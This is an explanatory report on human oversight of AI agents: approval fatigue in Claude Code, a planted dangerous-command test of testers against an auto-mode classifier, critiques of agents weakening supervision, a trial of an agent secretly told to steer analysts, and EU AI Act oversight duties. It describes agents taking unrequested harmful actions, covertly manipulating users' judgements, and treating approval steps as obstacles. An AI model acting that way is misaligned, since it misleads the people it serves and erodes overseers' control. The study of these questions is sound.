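### How much authority users give

Experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval more often than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed use from late 2025 to early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

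Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with about 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, but with experience they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

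The data fit this explanation but don't show that experienced users supervise as well as before. Users in manual mode can stop an action by rejecting it, and the interruption figures don't count rejections. Not all interruptions are supervision, either. About 32 percent added missing technical information or corrected the agent, 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14 percent came from users who had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the product more from the start than those who gave up early, so some of the rise in both figures may reflect who stayed.

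The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of its stops. Anthropic described such stops as an important kind of oversight. Auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working without asking for clarification, so it removes some of this oversight as well as the approval requests.

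Anthropic concluded that rules should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. It wants regulators to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company would benefit from such a policy. Its February figures don't test the policy, because they measure how often people interrupted an agent, not how often someone watching one would notice a dangerous action in time to stop it.

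### Why people stop reading the requests

*Approval fatigue* means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users respond by turning approval requests off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in "bypass permissions" mode. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules allowing certain commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done this too.

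Strict approval settings can therefore lead to looser control than moderate ones if users don't keep them. A user who gets 100 requests a day and turns them all off has less protection than one who gets five and reads them.

Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that people who keep reviewing also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same.

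The paper attributes the pattern to habit and a growing workload. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks, in which case more of the work would have deserved approval. They were also reviewing finished code, which is different from deciding whether a command should run. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers know little about whether developers who are careful about an agent's code are also careful about its actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a person reviewing an action has to judge both what the command will do and whether it belongs to the task the user set.

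### Approving a plan or a single command

In data that Anthropic published in August 2026, users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to carry out single actions but rejected 39 percent of its plans.

One likely reason is that a plan presents a choice the user understands and cares about, such as whether to repair an old program or replace it. The user also sees the plan before the work starts, when changing course is easy. A request to run a command interrupts the work and often contains technical text that is hard to judge out of context.

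However, many of the rejections counted in the 39 percent may be ordinary editing rather than users catching errors, because a user selects "No, keep planning" to ask for any change to a plan. Some users may have wanted a different design, and others may have remembered something they forgot to mention.

Approving a plan doesn't ensure that each later command is safe. The plan may say "remove unused files" without naming them, and the agent may discover a new obstacle halfway through. When a user approves a plan, Claude Code offers a choice between continuing in auto mode and approving each edit by hand. In auto mode, the person decides the goal and an automated check reviews the steps, which seems to give each the task it does best. The person's approval still depends on the agent's description of its own plan, and an agent can influence a person's judgement by how it presents the choices.

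### The planted command

To compare human approval with auto mode directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

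The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
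| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands could run only when both the tester and auto mode approved them, 943 dangerous commands would have been stopped, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. This would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

People add most to an automated check when they catch what it misses, and these testers rarely did. They stopped 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only six of the 116 (5 percent) that it missed. If their successes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

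The extra catches would also take a great deal of work. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer more than a million requests to encounter 1,053 dangerous commands, or about 175,000 requests for each command that only a person stopped. If reviewers had been more attentive and stopped half of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, reviewers and auto mode together would have stopped about 94.5 percent.

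The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This decline looks like fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain the low early rate, so shorter sessions alone would not make this kind of approval reliable.

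### How far to trust the comparison

The 97 percent approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read requests. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else will approve 99.9 percent. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99 percent of ordinary requests but rejected 90 percent of test cases in which an agent went too far. Researchers can tell whether reviewers are paying attention only if they know which requests were dangerous, so the planted command is better evidence.

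Anthropic's article gives no figure for how often the testers rejected safe commands, so their ability to tell safe from dangerous remains uncertain. If they rejected 3 percent of ordinary requests, as Claude Code's users do, their sensitivity would have been

d′ = z(0.97) − z(0.864) = 1.88 − 1.10 ≈ 0.8

The students in the drone-planning experiment scored about 2. By this estimate, the testers had some ability to recognise danger but were strongly biased towards approval (c ≈ −1.5). Making them more suspicious would not have solved the problem. With the same sensitivity and no bias towards approving or rejecting, they would have stopped about 65 percent of dangerous commands but also rejected about 35 percent of safe ones, which would have made the agent unusable. The testers needed requests that were easier to understand, or more reason to study them.

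The testers had less reason to be careful than most users do. The code was not theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. A developer working on a system they have maintained for years might do much better, particularly with a command that could damage their own work.

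Anthropic also sells the product, and auto mode lets customers use more of it. The company says that business users who adopted the mode submitted about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic designed the test and wrote the classifier's rules, so the dangerous commands may have resembled the kinds those rules already covered. Even so, the gap between 14 and 89 percent is so large that these problems probably do not explain all of it. An independent group could resolve much of the doubt by repeating the experiment with developers working on their own projects, using dangerous commands that Anthropic did not help choose.

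Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes by hand, so manual sessions may contain more opportunities for serious harm. A language model graded the sessions, and the figures don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

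The case for the automated check is strong when a person would otherwise approve everything. Anthropic itself said in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a careful reviewer, because the classifier will sometimes allow something that the person would have stopped. The tester experiment suggests that few people review carefully for long, but a firm can combine the two approaches by letting auto mode handle routine commands and requiring a person's approval for a short list of serious ones. The selective agent in the group-chat experiment worked in a similar way, asking only about messages that might reveal something private.

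### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

Some critics see a more fundamental problem than too many requests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make people worse at supervising them. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

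They argue that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also checking whether each step is correct, safe and in line with the plan. The agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can read them, and companies judge it mainly on speed and completed tasks. People cope by taking shortcuts. For instance, experienced developers have assumed that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct because it passes its tests.

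Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's "irony of automation" to coding agents. They argue that developers who delegate their work lose practice at judging it, and that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire that skill.

A tired user may approve a plan because it sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains the next model on it, the model may learn to write confident, simple plans that are easy to approve, which gives later users even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it when a company rewards approval instead of correct work that someone has properly checked.

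The evidence for these steps varies. The low detection rate in Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people supervise agents poorly, and the life-support simulation gave some support to the claim about lost practice. Neither study shows that months of using coding agents reduce a developer's ability to supervise them. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own reports and on studies of other work, including an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They describe the training loop only as a possibility. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that plans have not yet become too persuasive to question.

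Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help only people who have the attention and skill to use them. The third is that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary. They point out that nobody has demonstrated such models and that training often depends on the human judgements they think are deteriorating.

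### Remedies for developers and employers

Mitchell and colleagues want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share responsibility for oversight, instead of leaving it to the individual user. They propose more than 20 measures, including these:

| Problem | What the agent's developer can do | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | Define what the agent may do alone, and group related actions for review | Have a second person review important actions |
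| Approval without thought | Ask users for their own view before showing the agent's, or ask what their approval assumes | Stop rewarding people for the volume of work they approve |
| Fatigue | Detect when reviews become faster but approvals do not fall | Schedule breaks, and rotate people between tasks |
| Lost skill | Let users choose when to see the AI's output | Have people regularly do the work without AI |

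Extra questions before an approval might make people think, but if they appear on every request, they will drive more users to turn approval off. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A developer would therefore have to cut the number of requests before making each one more demanding. Breaks may help with the decline in detection over a session, but not with poor detection at the start.

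Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them, as Anthropic did with its testers. An employer could use the results to decide when someone needs a break or more training. A careful reviewer who catches 90 percent of planted errors would have a 1 percent chance (0.1 × 0.1) of missing two in a row. For someone who catches 13.6 percent, the chance would be about 75 percent. Even a few planted errors could therefore identify reviewers who had stopped paying attention.

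But planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. Employers could reduce this risk by reporting results only for whole teams, but then they would not know who needed a rest. People might also learn to recognise the planted commands without getting better at noticing real errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its work. A developer who wants to finish a task has a reason to approve the next command. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar reason for using a separate AI reviewer: the main agent's training to complete tasks pressures it to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

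Anthropic and its critics agree that people approve too much without looking, but they disagree about how to respond. Anthropic hands most of the decisions to software. Mitchell and colleagues would let software assist with checks that need no judgement, and would change the work so that people can still judge the rest. Auto mode can already stop many dangerous commands, but it gives users even less practice at recognising them, and users still have to take over when the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly. Anthropic could plant its dangerous command at that point to test whether people handle these rare requests better than routine ones.

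## Data analysts with the final say: how an AI agent influenced their choices

Automated checks can stop an agent from deleting a database, but there is no reason for them to block its recommendation of a sensible statistical method. Such recommendations can still affect how a project turns out, even if a person makes every decision. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) measured this influence in a randomized trial with 50 professional data analysts. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, the third was in its fellowship programme, and the agent was Anthropic's Claude Code.

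Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual view of expert work with an AI agent, in which the agent writes the code, does the calculations and offers advice, while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The analysts in the trial had the final say on every choice. But someone with the final say can still nearly always choose what the agent favours, so the trial measured the agent's influence separately from the analyst's formal authority.

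### A farm advice service and an undefined word

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advice service. About 40 percent of the members had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it. The service was worth extending only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. The board did not define "productivity", according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026).

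The analyst therefore had to choose between crop yield per hectare and crop yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose the advice raises a farm's yield by 6 percent and its costs by 4 percent. Yield per hectare rises by 6 percent, comfortably above the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost rises by only about 2 percent (1.06 / 1.04 ≈ 1.019), which is below it. The first measure makes sense if land is scarce, and the second if money is. Neither is a mistake, but they lead to opposite recommendations.

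The data scientist Stephen Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, shows all five decisions:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time at enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms' results directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
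| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The researchers gave the agent this position in a hidden instruction, which also required it to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts then worked with the agent for about an hour. All of them had passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another.

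### Measuring influence without a right answer

The usual measures of over-reliance, hit rates and correct rejection rates, can't be applied here because they depend on knowing which advice was right. Both options in each pair were defensible, so even an analyst who accepted every suggestion would not have accepted a wrong one.

The analyst and the agent might agree because they have similar preferences, so counting how often they agree would not show influence either. The coin flip solves this problem by deciding which measure the agent favours. Suppose that 80 of 100 analysts prefer yield per hectare and ignore the agent. If the agent favours yield per hectare, 80 of them will agree with it, and if it favours the other measure, 20 will. The average is 50 percent, and it would be the same whatever the analysts preferred. Agreement well above that has to come from the agent's influence.

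On the four analytical decisions, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. They also report the effect as a difference of 72 percentage points, because an option's share averaged 86 percent when the agent favoured it and 14 percent when the agent favoured the other option. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the agent's preference determined about 72 percent of the decisions. In the other 28 percent, participants would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured, and half of those choices happened to match its preference.

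| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Choosing a recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed and in roughly 7 percent when it agreed. The 60 percent probably comes from only a few dozen decisions, because the agent usually stated its view before the analyst had taken a side.

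The effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant. Based on a rough calculation from the p-value, the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 35 points. We would also expect a smaller effect at this stage, since the analyst already had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold. Some analysts could also avoid the choice by proposing a one-year trial of the service.

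But the agent had influenced the estimate itself. Its leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. Coin flips set the leans, so the analysts' own preferences can't explain the link. An analyst who rejected the agent's advice at the last step might therefore already have accepted most of the choices that led to it. The 82 percent is less certain than the main result because it comes from fewer than 50 recommendations and an analysis the researchers had not planned.

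### Whose decision it was

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Those who had followed all of the agent's leanings were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

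These answers are weaker evidence of self-deception than they may seem. People justifying a statistical method normally give the reasons for it and leave out who suggested it. Analysts might also have given the same arguments without any help, since each option has a few standard ones in its favour. The nearly identical wording is stronger evidence. The ownership rating concerned the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was smallest, and almost half of the analysts did not call even that more their own.

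Experts also misjudge influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listed prices of houses. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. A firm that asks its analysts how much an AI agent influenced them may therefore get sincere but inaccurate answers.

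### Persuaded, or just going along

An analyst might follow the agent because its arguments change what the analyst believes about the method, or because accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than working through the alternative. In the second case, the analyst doesn't need to have a view of the method.

The trial can't distinguish being persuaded from giving way, because both produce the same choice and every participant worked with an agent that argued for its side. On 39 percent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They may have been passive, or they may have read the argument and silently agreed, which would have left the same record. The analysts who changed sides seem to have been persuaded, though some may have given way to avoid a long discussion. Their later explanations don't settle this, since people can find reasons for a choice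 after making it.

Researchers could test whether the agent's arguments influence users by having it give reasons to one group and only propose the same option to another. If both groups followed it equally often, the arguments would have made little difference. The result would matter for design, because asking passive users for their own view might make them think, while users convinced by a one-sided case would need to hear the other side.

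Even if the agent persuaded every analyst, the trial would not show that they had used independent judgment. If the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would have heard an honest case for the other option and would probably have accepted it. Following the agent could change the board's decision, because the options were not interchangeable.

### An open argument with an undisclosed lean

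The agent was fairly transparent by the usual standards for a display. It stated which option it favoured and why, which covers much of the first two levels of Chen and colleagues' model. An analyst could have checked its reasons and found them sound, but could not have seen that an instruction had determined the preference before the agent looked at the data. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick reports that the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

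新智元 reports that Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result classic subconscious manipulation. The hidden instruction partly supports that description, but the agent argued openly and did not deceive anyone about the data. That makes the problem harder to fix, because a reviewer who looks for errors or false statements will not find any.

Disclosing the instruction would not be enough, because an agent can have a consistent preference without one. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Users who see only their own session cannot notice this pattern. An ordinary agent may be unable to explain where its preference comes from, but it can tell users that another defensible option exists and what the choice would change.

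The trial is also relevant to having users approve whole plans instead of single commands. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* favours this partly because it moves oversight to the overall strategy. The decisions in the trial were about strategy, and the agent's preference determined most of them. Users do reject many plans, however, so a written plan might have given the analysts a better chance to object. A plan that listed the options the agent had passed over would give them more to object to.

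### When many analysts use the same agent

An agent's consistent lean matters more when many analysts use the same agent. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions. Two of them would make the same four choices about 6 percent of the time. If both used an agent with the same leans and each followed it on 86 percent of decisions, they would make the same four choices about 33 percent of the time. A board that hired the second analyst to check the first could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

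The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety. How uniform agents are probably depends on the task. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) summarises a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI agents and economists reached similar median estimates on the same causal questions. The agents' estimates varied considerably from run to run, though the economists produced more extreme ones. The UK innovation charity Nesta found that an agent's statistical approach changed substantially with how it used the data.

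An organisation could also make its agents lean one way on purpose. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suggests that companies might write their values into the instructions of every agent their staff use, and that governments might let citizens vote on theirs. Publishing the instructions would deal with the secrecy, but Lasser still worries that everyone would make the same decisions, and therefore the same mistakes. Judging by the analysts' accounts of their own reasons, publishing an instruction also wouldn't help staff recognise its effect on a particular choice.

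### Does expertise protect people?

IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But all the participants had passed the same test, and 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

Expertise seems to help more when there are errors to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science used an agent on a hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less of it. The study is small, and participants chose how much to delegate. Its results need not conflict with the trial's, because knowing the field helps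 someone spot an invalid analysis, while a valid one contains no such errors to notice.

An agent with a hidden aim can also move people towards an option that is plainly worse. In September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues reported an experiment in which 233 people discussed everyday financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the results. Advisers secretly instructed to promote an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial cases and 20 in the emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. The analysts' agent was honest about the data, but this result suggests that a one-sided adviser's influence does not depend on such honesty, although these participants were not experts doing their own jobs.

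### Limits of the trial and ways to reduce the influence

The researchers acknowledge that they told the agent to take sides, so an ordinary agent might press its preferences less. They used one task with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. An analyst who knew the cooperative might have had a firm view on what its members meant by productivity, or could have asked the board. Lasser also suspects that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter little to them, as this one probably did. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor concern for an effect of 72 points, but a stronger reason to be cautious about the borderline results.

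Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and IT之家 reports that 55 percent of their analyses had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. They had chosen to work without AI, so they may also have differed from the others in skill. Even so, a firm that banned agents to keep its analysts' judgment independent might also get more mistakes.

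The researchers suggest keeping the agent but changing how it presents choices. It could point out when the analyst has reached a decision, give the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before offering its own. They did not test these changes in the trial. Analysts often gave up positions they had already taken, so asking first may not be enough if the agent then argues for one side.

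Turner proposes standing instructions that make an agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Turner would also want to know how the conclusions change under the alternatives. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent could easily run them all. If every result were above 4 percent, the choice of method would hardly matter. If half were below 3 percent, the analyst could show the board which choices made the difference and ask what the board meant by productivity.

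Developers could also test agents for one-sided advice before releasing them. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, and some worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 suggests testing whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence when it reviews research. For data analysis, developers could similarly count how often an agent mentions a defensible method it did not choose.

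Employers would have to give less weight to an expert's name on a recommendation. It normally counts as evidence of independent judgment, but Herdağdelen and colleagues think this evidence is becoming weaker. They advise organisations to identify the decisions that need a person's own view and to allow time for them. For those decisions, an employer could have analysts write down their choice and reasons before opening the agent, which would at least record what they thought beforehand.

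## The EU AI Act: the settings as legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, will soon make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that firms use to choose whom to hire. The Act covers all three settings that designers vary. Article 13 deals with transparency, Article 14 with human oversight and Article 15 with accuracy. None of these articles sets a fixed level, so designers still have to choose, but they will have to be able to justify their choices to a regulator.

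### Which systems count, and who must comply

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as detecting cheating in exams, predicting criminal offences or hiring. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the hiring entry includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates.

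A provider can claim an exception for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider must then document its reasons, including why the system does not profile people, and register the system in an EU database.

A high-risk AI system stays high-risk when a person is put in charge, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The law firm Arthur Cox draws this point from draft guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a hiring tool can be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, even when a recruiter formally makes the final decision. The trial with data analysts supports this approach, since the analysts had the final say and still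 mostly chose what the agent favoured.

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops or commissions a system and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. Providers outside the EU must comply if they sell there, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The recruiters' assistant fits the high-risk category most clearly of the AI teammates in the earlier experiments. The Act exempts purely military systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include writing code. An office agent that comments on people's tone could count as high-risk if its provider intended it to evaluate staff.

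### Transparency through instructions

Article 13 of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of the article concerns the instructions that come with the system, which must cover its purpose, tested accuracy, circumstances that could lower that accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. When appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

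Instructions like these help a company decide whether to buy a system and where to use it, while the displays in the drone experiments helped an operator judge one recommendation at a time. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could apparently comply without showing reasons for every recommendation, as long as the deployer could still interpret the results.

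### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseer to:

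- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every action. If it was proportionate to the risk, a system could act first and let someone reverse the result, like the drones in the "veto" arrangement. This approach would be hard to defend for an action nobody can undo.

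The clause on automation bias is weaker than it may look, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Many students in the life-support experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning that the aid was imperfect. A warning in the manual or on a training slide might satisfy a narrow reading of the clause without making anyone check more carefully.

Article 14 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person catches 60 percent of wrong matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, a wrong match gets past both 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40 percent for one person. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a blurred picture that misleads one person will often mislead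 the other.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of the technology, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

### Accuracy without a pass mark

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). It sets no minimum figure, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to assess it in the instructions for use. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks.

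The system must also withstand errors and attacks, including attempts to tamper with its training data. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's own biased output shapes what it learns. For example, a hiring tool that learned from recruiters' decisions could copy its own earlier recommendations.

These duties concern the system's accuracy, but a more accurate system need not lead to better decisions, as with Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Article 15 also requires consistent performance but does not specify whether an updated system must still be right wherever the old version was right, which mattered greatly to the players in Bansal and colleagues' game.

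### The employer's part

A provider can design a good interface but can't control how many applications a recruiter has to read in a morning. Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, therefore gives deployers duties too. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

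Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Anyone who uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must also tell those people. Job applicants would therefore learn that the recruiter had used an AI system, but not necessarily how much the recruiter relied on it.

### Software that ranks job applicants

The European Commission gives the example of an employment agency whose software ranks candidates for vacancies. The software is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, and the exceptions don't apply because its rankings directly affect whom the agency refers to employers. The Commission adds that caseworkers may rely heavily on the software to get through many applications.

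Suppose the provider of such software tests it on 1,000 old applications, and experienced recruiters have judged 200 of the applicants to be qualified. The software shortlists 200 people:

| | Shortlisted | Not shortlisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Not qualified | 50 | 750 | 800 |

The software is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so the provider could declare an accuracy of 90 percent. But software that shortlisted nobody would be 80 percent accurate, because only 200 of the applicants are qualified. A useful declaration would add that the software finds 75 percent of the qualified applicants, and would break that figure down by characteristics such as age. If the software finds 85 of 100 qualified applicants under 45 and only 65 of 100 older ones, an employer needs to know about that gap and could not see it from the average.

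The four articles could then lead to a design like this:

| Article | What the ranking software and its user would need |
|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions that give the software's purpose, its results by group where appropriate, and the kinds of CV it handles badly; enough information to interpret a rank |
| 14 | Access to every application, a way to change or ignore the ranking, and a stop control that holds applications instead of rejecting them |
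| 15 | Declared accuracy and the measures used, steady performance over time, and protection against CVs written to trick the software |
| 26 | A trained recruiter with the authority and support to disagree with the ranking, regular monitoring, saved logs, and notice to applicants |

Access to every application matters most. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist can use an override button to remove the 50 unqualified people on it, but cannot find the 50 qualified people the software left out.

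### The new timetable

None of this is compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. It delays those duties until 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It also moves AI in machinery, which would include many factory robots, to separate machinery rules that must offer consistent protection by August 2028.

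Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model, so a company could release a ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged to private employers without ever meeting Article 14. Modern software is updated often and may lose the exemption, depending on which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

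### Standards and guidance on oversight

A harmonised standard is a technical standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. Companies that follow one can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act came only in October 2026. It is EN 18286, which covers a provider's quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

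The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Public comments closed on 7 October 2026, according to the entry by DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as a set of concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The standard may therefore help more with designing a ranking screen than with a recruiter's workload.

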